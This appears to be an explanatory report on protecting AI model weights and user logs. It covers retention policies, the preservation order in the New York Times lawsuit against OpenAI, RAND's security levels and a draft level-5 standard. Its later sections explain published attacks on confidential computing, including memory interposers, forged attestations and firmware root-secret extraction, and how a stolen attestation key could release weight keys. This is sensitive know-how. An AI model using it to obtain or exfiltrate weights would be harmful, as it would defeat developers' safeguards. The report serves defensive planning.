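OpenAI says it permanently deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same period for its consumer products. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs within 30 days whether or not the customer asks, but may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. In October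 2025, Anthropic said it would keep chats for up to five years if users let it train on them.

Investigators want logs kept longer because they may learn of a break-in months after it happened. In 2023, for instance, an organisation found from its logs that intruders were using a stolen Microsoft signing key. But most investigations depend on audit logs, which contain little that users wrote. A developer can therefore keep audit logs for years and conversations for weeks, and save conversations beyond that only if they are needed for an open investigation.

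Abuse that develops slowly is still hard to detect when logs are kept briefly. If someone asks one innocent-looking question a month, a 30-day log will hold only one or two of them. A developer could keep the results of its automated checks for longer than the text. In July 2024, Anthropic said it kept safety scores for seven years, but kept flagged prompts from its consumer and test services for at most two. An investigator can see from an old score that software once flagged an account, but without the text nobody can check whether the software was right, which is unfair to a user whose harmless question was flagged.

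### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a developer's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news organisations joined in. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

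On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*; Wang, 2025). She noted that OpenAI still hadn't said it would do this without an order, and that the news organisations' latest letter suggested it was deleting a significant number of conversations. Three days later, she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

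OpenAI called the order a sweeping overreach that broke its privacy commitments. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), Wang replied at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever" and that the data wouldn't become public. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they are using the model to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving chats would understate the infringement. OpenAI's privacy objection also had merit, because most people who delete a chat presumably have nothing to do with the case, and the order required OpenAI to keep their chats too.

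The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and ordinary API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and it didn't affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI kept none of their data. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had listed. OpenAI therefore had to go on storing a ChatGPT conversation that someone in Chicago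 deleted in June 2025, but not one deleted in Paris the same day.

### What became of the logs

The news organisations also sought a sample of the logs, and in January 2026 Stein upheld an order to give them 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected works, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A company's opponents in a lawsuit can thus obtain conversations it stored for its own purposes, though without users' names.

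Anonymising the conversations was difficult because a company has to remove enough to protect its users without destroying the evidence. In their motion for sanctions, the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI first delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation. They quote Wang as saying that the redactions made the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions about five weeks later.

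More seriously, they allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace over a million conversations in the sample, about 5%, because it had deleted the ones originally selected. They also say it compressed tens of billions of others so that nobody could search them, and misled the court about its ability to search its logs. By their account, Wang said in February 2026 that OpenAI's compliance with the order was still an open issue.

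These are one side's claims, which an OpenAI spokesperson called "blatantly false allegations" and an attempt to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI told the court in August that it had neither violated the order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). At the start of November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

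A deletion program keeps deleting until somebody changes it, so a developer should prepare for legal holds (duties to keep data for a court case) before it receives one. If each conversation has its own data key, the KMS can wrap the affected keys again under a hold key before the deletion program destroys the usual copies. Only the legal team could use the hold key, so the engineers who run the deletion program couldn't read the held chats. When the hold ends, the developer destroys the hold key. If the developer instead used one key per day for all customers, it would have to keep everybody's conversations from that day to preserve one person's, or decrypt them all and pick out the ones it needs.

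## What security experts recommend

Too few thefts of model weights are known to calculate how much any one control reduces the risk, so developers deciding who may use which key have to rely on the judgement of people who protect or break into similar systems. RAND based its five security levels on that judgement.

### How RAND scored the attacks

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. (The study's own conclusion gives the total as 31.)

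The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. They had no public evidence of a real case for a few of the 38 attacks on their list, but included them because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or because several experts knew of cases that aren't public.

The experts then scored each attack for each group, from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). These scores bear most directly on credentials and keys:

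| Attack | Amateur | Professional hacker | Criminal group or insider | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a less secure alternative login | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exploiting a flaw in encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
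| Obtaining secret material that undermines a security protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

According to these scores, even a top-priority state operation has about a 50% chance of exploiting a flaw in encryption or authentication, but it is very likely to succeed in tricking or bribing someone or finding a poorly guarded copy of the weights. A developer with a spare week would therefore probably gain more from looking for forgotten copies than from choosing a stronger cipher.

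The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so each score is the researchers' estimate of the experts' central view. Each score also covers one step in stealing the weights rather than the whole theft.

A bigger limitation is that the experts scored attacks on an average technology company with level 1 security, except where an attack was aimed at a specific defence. The 4 for bribery therefore applies to a company that has done little to prevent it. RAND gave no matching scores for a company at level 3, so nobody can use the table to work out how much safer that company would be.

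To build the levels, RAND first assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents, then adjusted the assignments over several rounds of comments. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for a professional hacker and 4 for a criminal group, so most defences against insiders start at level 3. The rule leaves out any attack with a 20% or lower chance of success, which is risky if attackers keep trying. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success.

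### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The main additions for keys, people and logs are:

| Level and attacker | Keys | People | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one amateur, several days, $1,000 | At least 128-bit encryption | Access only for relevant groups | Which account opened the weights, and when |
| 2: one professional, several weeks, $10,000 | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a KMS | Hardware security keys for sensitive work | Entries that nobody can edit |
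| 3: ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Dedicated machines for keys | Two approvers for sensitive code; limits on how many people have access | Staff review a sample of sensitive activity |
| 4: 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Confidential computing | No one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | Hardware prevents editing |
| 5: 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | No recovery of lost keys | Nobody works on the system alone | No major addition |

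RAND's Level 2 is mostly ordinary good practice. The whole development team can still have access, and the threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Level 2 does already protect the logs, so someone who steals a researcher's credential shouldn't be able to erase the evidence, even if they can read the weights.

At level 3, RAND recommends that the machines holding the encryption keys not run less secure software or serve other companies, as ordinary cloud machines often do. It would let up to 100 people run their own code on a server with capped output, up to 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 copy the weights. It also recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The security team should have at least two dozen people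 or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger.

The limits on access are set as a number of people. A developer applying them in 2026 also has to decide whether to include employees' AI agents in that number, since an agent with its own credential provides another way to gain access.

For level 4, RAND recommends that the protected hardware generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. The hardware should run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. Taken literally, this rules out using a KMS to send data keys to servers that pass attestation, because those keys would also exist outside the server. A developer might have to encrypt the weights separately for every protected machine, which would make it slower to add servers when demand rises. RAND leaves open how to copy weights between such machines.

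Level 4 logs can go through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction. The serving machines can send entries through it to a separate network, but nobody can send a command back to delete them, even with a stolen administrator password.

### What counts as an independent layer

RAND recommends two independent security layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. It considers layers independent if the security team believes that each would remain secure even after an attacker had completely undermined all the others.

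Many sensible pairs of defences don't provide two layers of protection against the same intruder. For example, an intruder who takes over a serving machine finds the weights already decrypted, so a developer can't count encrypted storage as a second layer against that intruder.

Confidential computing, which runs the model inside protected hardware, and a slow network cable can each still protect the weights if the other fails. An attacker who defeats the hardware and reads the weights could need years to copy them out through the cable. If someone replaces the cable with a fast one, the hardware still releases only the model's answers.

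Two layers of security are not independent if the same credential can open both. For example, if one administrator account can both approve new software for the protected hardware and raise a software limit on outgoing data, a thief with that account can defeat both controls, so the developer should count them as one layer. A slow cable is better than a software limit because nobody can raise its speed by logging in. RAND says that from security level 4 upwards, developers can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

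Under this definition, using a single credential for everything is unacceptable from level 3 upwards. A level 3 company will still have single sign-on, which is on the level 1 list, but if several controls depend on that login, the company can count at most one of them as an independent layer.

RAND doesn't name the eight layers. Finding eight that share no administrator, chip supplier or login system would be hard for any company. The test also depends on what the security team believes, and a team that has overlooked a shared dependency will count too many layers.

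### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and differed over details at level 3. They disagreed about what is possible at levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people look like a compromise.

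The number of people with access may matter less than the number who must act together to copy the weights. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of selling access (an invented figure), a group of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including at least one seller, and a group of 20 has a 2% chance. But if copying the weights takes two people, the group of 100 must include at least two sellers, which has a chance below 0.5%. The true chance would be higher if a spy agency that had recruited one employee went looking for a second, but a two-person rule could still reduce the risk more than a large cut in the number of people with access.

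The suggested output limits, which the experts also disagreed about, are not very consistent. For a 1 TB model, the example limit at level 4 is 50 GB a year. At level 5, RAND allows 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, though several people must review and approve each transfer.

The experts agreed more readily on which measures to recommend than on which mattered most. This makes it hard for a company that can't afford all of them to choose. They did agree overwhelmingly on two. The first was modern, well-run basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't control or monitor much else. The second was confidential computing, which they saw as the next big step, although it wasn't ready for production use on AI chips in mid-2024.

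Some of the evidence behind these opinions is secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, public records understate the danger, and these experts may be right to worry more than others do. But outsiders can't examine those attacks or tell whether a particular control would have stopped them.

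### What the field wants to build next

In a 2026 survey, Gekker and colleagues asked what the whole field should work on, so the answers include government policy as well as technology. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, followed by better sharing of incident information. Confidential computing ranked fourth, just behind permission frameworks for AI agents. A tamper-proof "secure weight module", a hardware device for holding a model's weights, ranked eighth.

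None of those three technical projects ranked in the top six for cost-effectiveness. A library of security resources came first, followed by specifications for testing by simulated attackers and then plans for responding to incidents. This is to be expected if the experts were considering effort, since a response plan costs much less than a new kind of chip. A developer can write a response plan this year, but will probably have to wait for a secure weight module.

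Interviews can show what experts want built, but not whether it will work. Gekker and colleagues also disclose conflicts of interest, which affect some rankings more than others. Staff of Irregular, a firm that sells AI security testing, helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the firm could profit from specifications for testing by simulated attackers. The firm has less obvious reason to favour confidential computing, which RAND's experts had already strongly supported in 2024.

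### Whether level 5 is within reach

In 2024 RAND said that level 5 security was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND also defined level 5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, while a level 5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority state operations.

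*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable, which would weaken the protection that the lower levels provide. RAND defined its attackers by people, time and money. If AI lets ten criminals do the work of 100 specialists, a company at level 3 will face attacks that RAND expected only from states.

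The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is working out what level 5 would require in practice. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described it as a group of about 40 people who wanted American AI companies to be able to deploy level 5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) hosts the task force, and IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a draft standard and a roadmap among the group's main products.

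Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Their group had about 100 people on its technical side by then. They concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach security level 5 within six months of deciding to.

Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems inside a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't write code there. The AI chips store their keys in a part that the host computer can't read. The most sensitive operations on the weights or their keys require two people, and for the weights at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance. A company could enforce the two-person rule by splitting a secret between them or by using approval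 software.

Thiergart and colleagues require network traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. A flaw in one company's product then exposes nothing as long as the other device still works. The two layers aren't independent if one administrator controls the keys to both devices, so a developer should split that job between administrators too.

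The draft also has five "sensitivity levels", which grade jobs rather than assets, according to the access each job gives. Someone at the third level has to report foreign contacts, someone at the fourth has to give notice of travel, and weight custodians at the fifth accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present there at all times. The company repeats its background checks every 18 months at the first level and every 13 months at the fifth. RAND recommends more frequent checks, every six months, at its own level 3, although the draft adds intensive monitoring between checks.

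Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and ask whether any long-distance link can be safe from the strongest states. They also say that current chips lack some of the security features level 5 requires, and that chip makers take years to add them. The target of 2028 or 2029 therefore depends on chip makers and governments as well as AI developers.

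The three documents also drew on some of the same people. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, two of RAND's authors, helped write the 2026 agenda. RAND thanks Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables for their contributions, and all three are also listed as contributors to the Task Force's draft. Bolina is an author of the agenda too. These people are well qualified, but the overlap makes agreement among the documents weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached the same conclusions.

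Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so their draft doesn't cover a public service. For a company that wants to offer a level 5 model to customers, RAND suggests keeping the weights inside an HSM-like device that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

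## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that guards keys

The device RAND had in mind, which would run a model but never output its weights, is still a research goal. Confidential computing is the closest thing developers can use today, and researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 breaking it.

A server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, because arithmetic on encrypted numbers normally gives wrong answers. Suppose a toy cipher adds 5 to every weight, so that a weight of 3 becomes 8. If a chip multiplies the 8 by an input of 2 and then decrypts the result, it gets 16 − 5 = 11 instead of 3 × 2 = 6. Some kinds of encryption do allow calculation, but they are far too slow for a large model.

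### How the hardware keeps the host out

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP keep a cloud company's control software out of a customer's virtual machine by encrypting the machine's memory with keys that the software never has. The processor decrypts the data only inside itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this to its GPUs, the accelerators that most developers use. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts its links to the processor and other GPUs.

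That paper describes the weights as protected the whole time, but Jain and colleagues explained that they are unencrypted in the GPU's main memory. The chip only blocks the host from reading them there.

Nvidia made confidential computing generally available on its H100 chip in June 2024, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and now offers it on the H200 and Blackwell chips too. *πCreds* (2026) attributes most of the slowdown from confidential computing to moving data between the processor and GPU. Many language models therefore run almost as fast as usual, which makes sense for a service that loads its weights once and then moves mostly text.

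### Releasing a key to one machine

Encrypted memory is of little use if the KMS hands the data keys to any program with a valid login. In attested key release, the KMS also demands proof of what the machine is running:

1. As the software loads, the processor calculates a hash of it, called the measurement. Any change to the software changes the measurement.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and submits the public key for signing, along with a random number that the KMS has just sent.
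3. The processor signs the measurement, the public key and the random number with a key that its maker built into the chip.
4. The GPU signs a report on its own configuration. The keys for its encrypted link stay locked until the checks on both reports succeed.
5. The KMS checks the signatures against the makers' certificates, then compares the measurement and the firmware versions with its release policy. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse last week's statement.
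6. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data keys and encrypts them with the program's public key. Someone who intercepts the reply can't read it, because only that program has the private key.

The developer no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators with the contents of memory, but must trust the chip makers. *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on proving facts about large models, assumes an attacker who controls the host machine and everything outside the protected virtual machine. It also assumes Intel's processor and Nvidia's H100 work as described. If either is flawed, the signatures may still be valid but no longer prove anything.

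Protecting the weights depends just as much on who approves the software. An approved build might contain a debugging feature that writes memory to disk. The build's measurement would be correct, so the KMS would release the keys, and the weights would leak through the debugging feature.

The third party that must be trusted is anyone who can edit the release policy, because they could approve a program of their own. Changes to the policy therefore need the same two approvers and the same delay as changes to the loading code.

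### Users' privacy and the developer's weights

Companies use the same hardware for two purposes, protecting users' data and protecting model weights. Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, to keep users' data from Apple itself. The phone encrypts its request for servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection, and Apple's administrators have no remote login to those servers. Google's Private AI Compute places models such as Gemini in protected environments on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to Wang and colleagues. Anthropic, which worked on confidential inference with Pattern Labs (the security firm now called Irregular), wants to protect both its users' data and its weights.

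The user's device checks the attestation when the aim is to protect privacy from the company running the service, while the developer's KMS checks it when the aim is to protect weights from the owner of the machine. A service can easily achieve one without the other. If the approved software copies every prompt into the developer's logs, the weights may be safe from the cloud company while users have no privacy from the developer. A customer who reads that a service uses confidential computing should ask who checks the attestation.

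A host that can't read protected memory may still see which parts of it a program uses. Software that splits a prompt into tokens reads different places in memory for different words, and the host can work out the prompt from that pattern. Weights are less exposed to this because a weight's value doesn't affect where the program looks for it.

A successful forgery does more damage when the target is model weights, because an attacker who fools the KMS once gets the data keys for a whole model, while one who fools a phone gets the prompts that the phone sends to the false server. Wang and colleagues point out that protected hardware secures only the place where a model runs, so it does not protect a copy that has already left it.

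### Attacks through the memory

In September and October 2025, two academic teams published three attacks on this hardware. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the hardware for their attack, Battering RAM, for less than 50 euros. KU Leuven says the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers. Intel says it allows an attacker to read and write at will in memory protected by SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and the chip makers responded with firmware fixes. According to a talk summary from TU Graz, Battering RAM defeats those fixes.

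The attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples and says the attack leaves no trace.

The second attack, WireTap, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University and reads memory traffic without changing it. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports that the researchers recovered the key SGX uses to sign its attestations, so an attacker could pose as genuine Intel hardware. The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same once encrypted. An observer who recognises repeats can gradually learn what they stand for.

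Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes them as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. For a few weeks, developers with newer machines could consider themselves unaffected.

### TEE.fail and the GPU

The WireTap team then did the same with DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team built its own for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

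Researchers tested the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. They extracted the key that certifies the Intel machine's attestations. The machine had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status, so a KMS that required the latest firmware would have accepted it. With that key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX attestation, even for software running without protection on any processor.

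On the AMD machine, the researchers took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from a malicious host, but it doesn't work against a device attached to the memory itself. This result is narrower than the one for Intel because the stolen key belonged to the program and not to the chip's attestation system.

The GPU result matters most for model weights. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. This let them run GPU workloads, including a language-model service, without any protection while still passing Nvidia's check. They didn't break Nvidia's chip or steal its signing key.

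A GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The KMS relies on software in the protected virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to a particular server, and on the processor's signature to confirm what that software is. If an attacker can forge the processor's signature, the GPU's report proves very little. A KMS that requires attestation from two chip makers may therefore appear to have two independent checks when it has one.

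*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account saying that TEE.fail takes three minutes and also requires the attacker to compromise the core of the operating system. That requirement is little reassurance, since confidential computing is meant to withstand a compromised operating system.

### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are out of scope. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel pointed to its 2021 statement of this position and declined to list the problem as a vulnerability. It recommended an optional integrity mode, available on its newer processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel said its position hadn't changed.

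AMD replied in much the same way. It planned no fixes for the KU Leuven team's attack (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or for TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). However, a maker can still fix a flaw that it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 that AMD issued as an additional precaution against another attack that needs physical access.

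The memory attacks are harder to fix because the weakness is in the hardware. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to 1 TB. A frontier model is roughly that size, so developers can't go back to the older design. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They say Intel told them that no update could change the encryption on current processors.

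The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts that company's guards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes these products as essentially collaborations between the chip maker, which handles attacks by software, and the cloud operator. But a developer protecting valuable weights may worry about the operator's staff. OpenAI named datacentre technicians among the people who might steal weights or be recruited to do so, and Intel and AMD exclude attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware, such as a technician with a soldering iron.

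### An attack without physical access

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need physical access to AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can replace its firmware, which a cloud administrator could do remotely.

AMD had planned for the theft of keys from old firmware. Each chip contains a root secret, and the key that signs attestations depends on both the secret and the firmware's version number, which runs from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip hashes the root secret 255 − v times for version v:

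- For version 10 it hashes the secret 245 times.
- For version 11 it hashes the secret 244 times.

Someone with the result for version 11 can hash it once more to get the result for version 10. Going from 10 to 11 would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible. So an attacker who breaks into a machine running version 10 can't pass it off as version 11 to a customer who insists on that version.

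This works only if the root secret stays secret. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They could then extract the root secret because AMD had protected the part of the chip that stores it against reading but not properly against writing. With the root secret, anyone can calculate the signing key for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet, so updating the firmware doesn't help once a chip's root secret has been extracted.

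Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026. AMD acknowledged it and published a security brief in May. Shen and Qin reported the extraction of the root secret in April and have published code for the whole attack, so others don't have to repeat their research.

Milan processors date from 2021, and the result doesn't show that newer AMD chips have the same flaw. A developer can simply change its key-release policy to exclude Milan machines. The general worry is harder to remove because customers can't inspect these security processors, and in this case the makers' distinction between physical and software attacks gave no protection.

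### What a stolen attestation key opens

*πCreds* describes the extraction of an attestation key as completely invalidating attestation's guarantees. A thief with the key can sign a statement that names the approved software and includes the thief's own public key. The signature is valid, so the KMS encrypts the data keys to that public key. A thief who also has the encrypted weights can then decrypt them.

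Attestation normally proves that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel chip, a thief can buy a server and take it apart at home, without getting into the developer's data centre.

A developer can prevent this by listing the individual chips that may receive keys. Intel says that the owners of machines can show which ones they control through the certificates they hold. According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects are now adopting such lists, or checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud site. The thief then has to reach one particular set of machines, probably under guard. Here is how some possible rules compare:

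| What the KMS requires | Attestation key from the thief's own server | Attestation key from one of the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine chip with current firmware | Releases the keys | Releases the keys |
| A chip on the developer's list | Refuses | Releases the keys |
| A listed chip and a separate workload identity | Refuses | Refuses, unless the thief has also stolen the identity |
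| All of these, and a matching planned server start | Refuses | Refuses, unless the thief can also schedule or take over a start |

The workload identity in the third row has to be independent of hardware attestation. Some identity services use attestation to decide which program is making a request. If the developer's service does, the thief can use the same forged statement to get an identity, then pass both checks by presenting the statement and the identity to the KMS.

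Splitting the wrapping key among several key servers has the same limitation. If all the servers decide by checking the same chip's signature, an attacker can pass every check with one forged statement.

A developer may have separate wrapping keys for its weights, serving systems and logs, but let the KMS release all of them to any machine that passes attestation. An attacker with one extracted attestation key could then unlock everything, just as with the single administrator credential that the separate keys were supposed to replace. A better policy would give each server only the keys for the model it runs. Access to stored audit logs could require human approval instead of attestation, since investigators rarely need those logs within seconds.

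A stolen attestation key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft, and the attack may leave no trace on the machine. The theft is probably easiest to detect at the KMS, where any forged request must appear. If the KMS records show a key release that matches no planned start, or two requests from the same chip in different places, the developer can stop trusting that chip and investigate. By then the thief may already have one model's data keys, but the developer can still protect the others.

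Confidential computing is still useful, because most of these attacks require someone to open a server and attach a device to it, which is much harder than reading unprotected memory with ordinary software. But a developer should treat attestation as only one layer of defense, and should require other conditions as well before releasing a key to the weights.

### A secure weight module

A secure weight module would go further than confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues, who ranked it among the field's priorities, describe it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware to protect weights against theft or misuse. An HSM already does something similar for encryption keys, but a key may be only 32 bytes long, and the HSM uses it for short calculations. A weight module would have to hold about a terabyte and run the whole model at full speed.

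The memory would have to be inside the tamper-resistant casing, because the 2025 attacks all went through the connection between processor and memory. If each chip holds 200 GB, a 1 TB model needs at least five, before counting the memory for users' conversations. The designers would have to either enclose all the chips together or encrypt the links between them with something better than today's memory encryption.

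An HSM uses little power, but a single AI chip can use about a kilowatt, and cooling it requires openings or pipes in the casing that an attacker could try to exploit. Sealing the module also complicates repairs, because a technician can't open it to replace a faulty chip. The module should erase its keys if anyone tries, so the operator would have to replace the whole unit and load the model again from an encrypted copy.

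The module also needs very low output bandwidth. Suppose it produces 5,000 tokens a second from a vocabulary of 131,072. At 17 bits per token, that is about 918 MB a day. Even if a thief could fill every token with stolen data, a 1 TB model would take about three years to copy, though a 62.5 GB compressed version would take only 68 days. The thief would first have to change what the module computes. Fixed functions would make that much harder than on a general-purpose server, where an intruder can run any program.

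Fixed functions are also the main drawback, because researchers keep changing how models work and a module that can run only current designs would soon be useless. If the maker allows updates, whoever signs them can add a function that outputs the weights. The developer would need several people, and preferably more than one organisation, to approve each update.

Preventing misuse takes more work than preventing theft. A module that accepts any prompt from the serving stack would keep its weights from an intruder who had taken over that stack, but the intruder could still query the model with the safety filters switched off. To prevent this, designers would have to put the filters and customer checks inside the module. Each addition brings more software that could contain a flaw, and developers change their filters often.

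## Thefts and insider cases at AI companies

In the best-documented thefts and break-ins at AI companies, the intruders had valid logins, found exposed keys, or came in through a supplier's software, and none needed to attach a circuit board to a server.

As of early November 2026, no theft of a leading developer's closed weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues knew of none as of December 2025. Intruders got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but OpenAI says the code store they reached doesn't hold the weights, and Anthropic says the intruders there didn't access any weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in early 2026 that it hadn't seen state-linked groups attack frontier models directly, but had often seen private companies try to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

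### Leaks by people who were allowed to have the weights

In February 2023 Meta released Llama, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, letting anyone download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

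Before these leaks, Meta and Mistral had given other people readable copies of the weights, which the companies' own encryption keys and approval rules could no longer protect. The leaks are therefore consistent with there being no confirmed thefts.

The risk of this kind of leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of passing the files on (an invented figure). The chance of a leak is then 4.9% with ten recipients and 99.3% with a thousand.

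Mistral had watermarked its copy with a hidden mark that shows where it came from. A watermark can identify the customer responsible, and customers who know about it may be more careful, but it can't recover the weights.

### How many thefts could stay hidden

A theft enters the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody then discloses it. Even several thefts could leave no trace there:

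| Thefts that really happened | Chance that none is public, if each has a 10% chance of becoming public | The same, if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 4% | Almost zero |

Nobody knows what percentage of weight thefts become public. But unless nearly all do, the lack of publicly known cases is much stronger evidence against dozens of thefts than against one or two.

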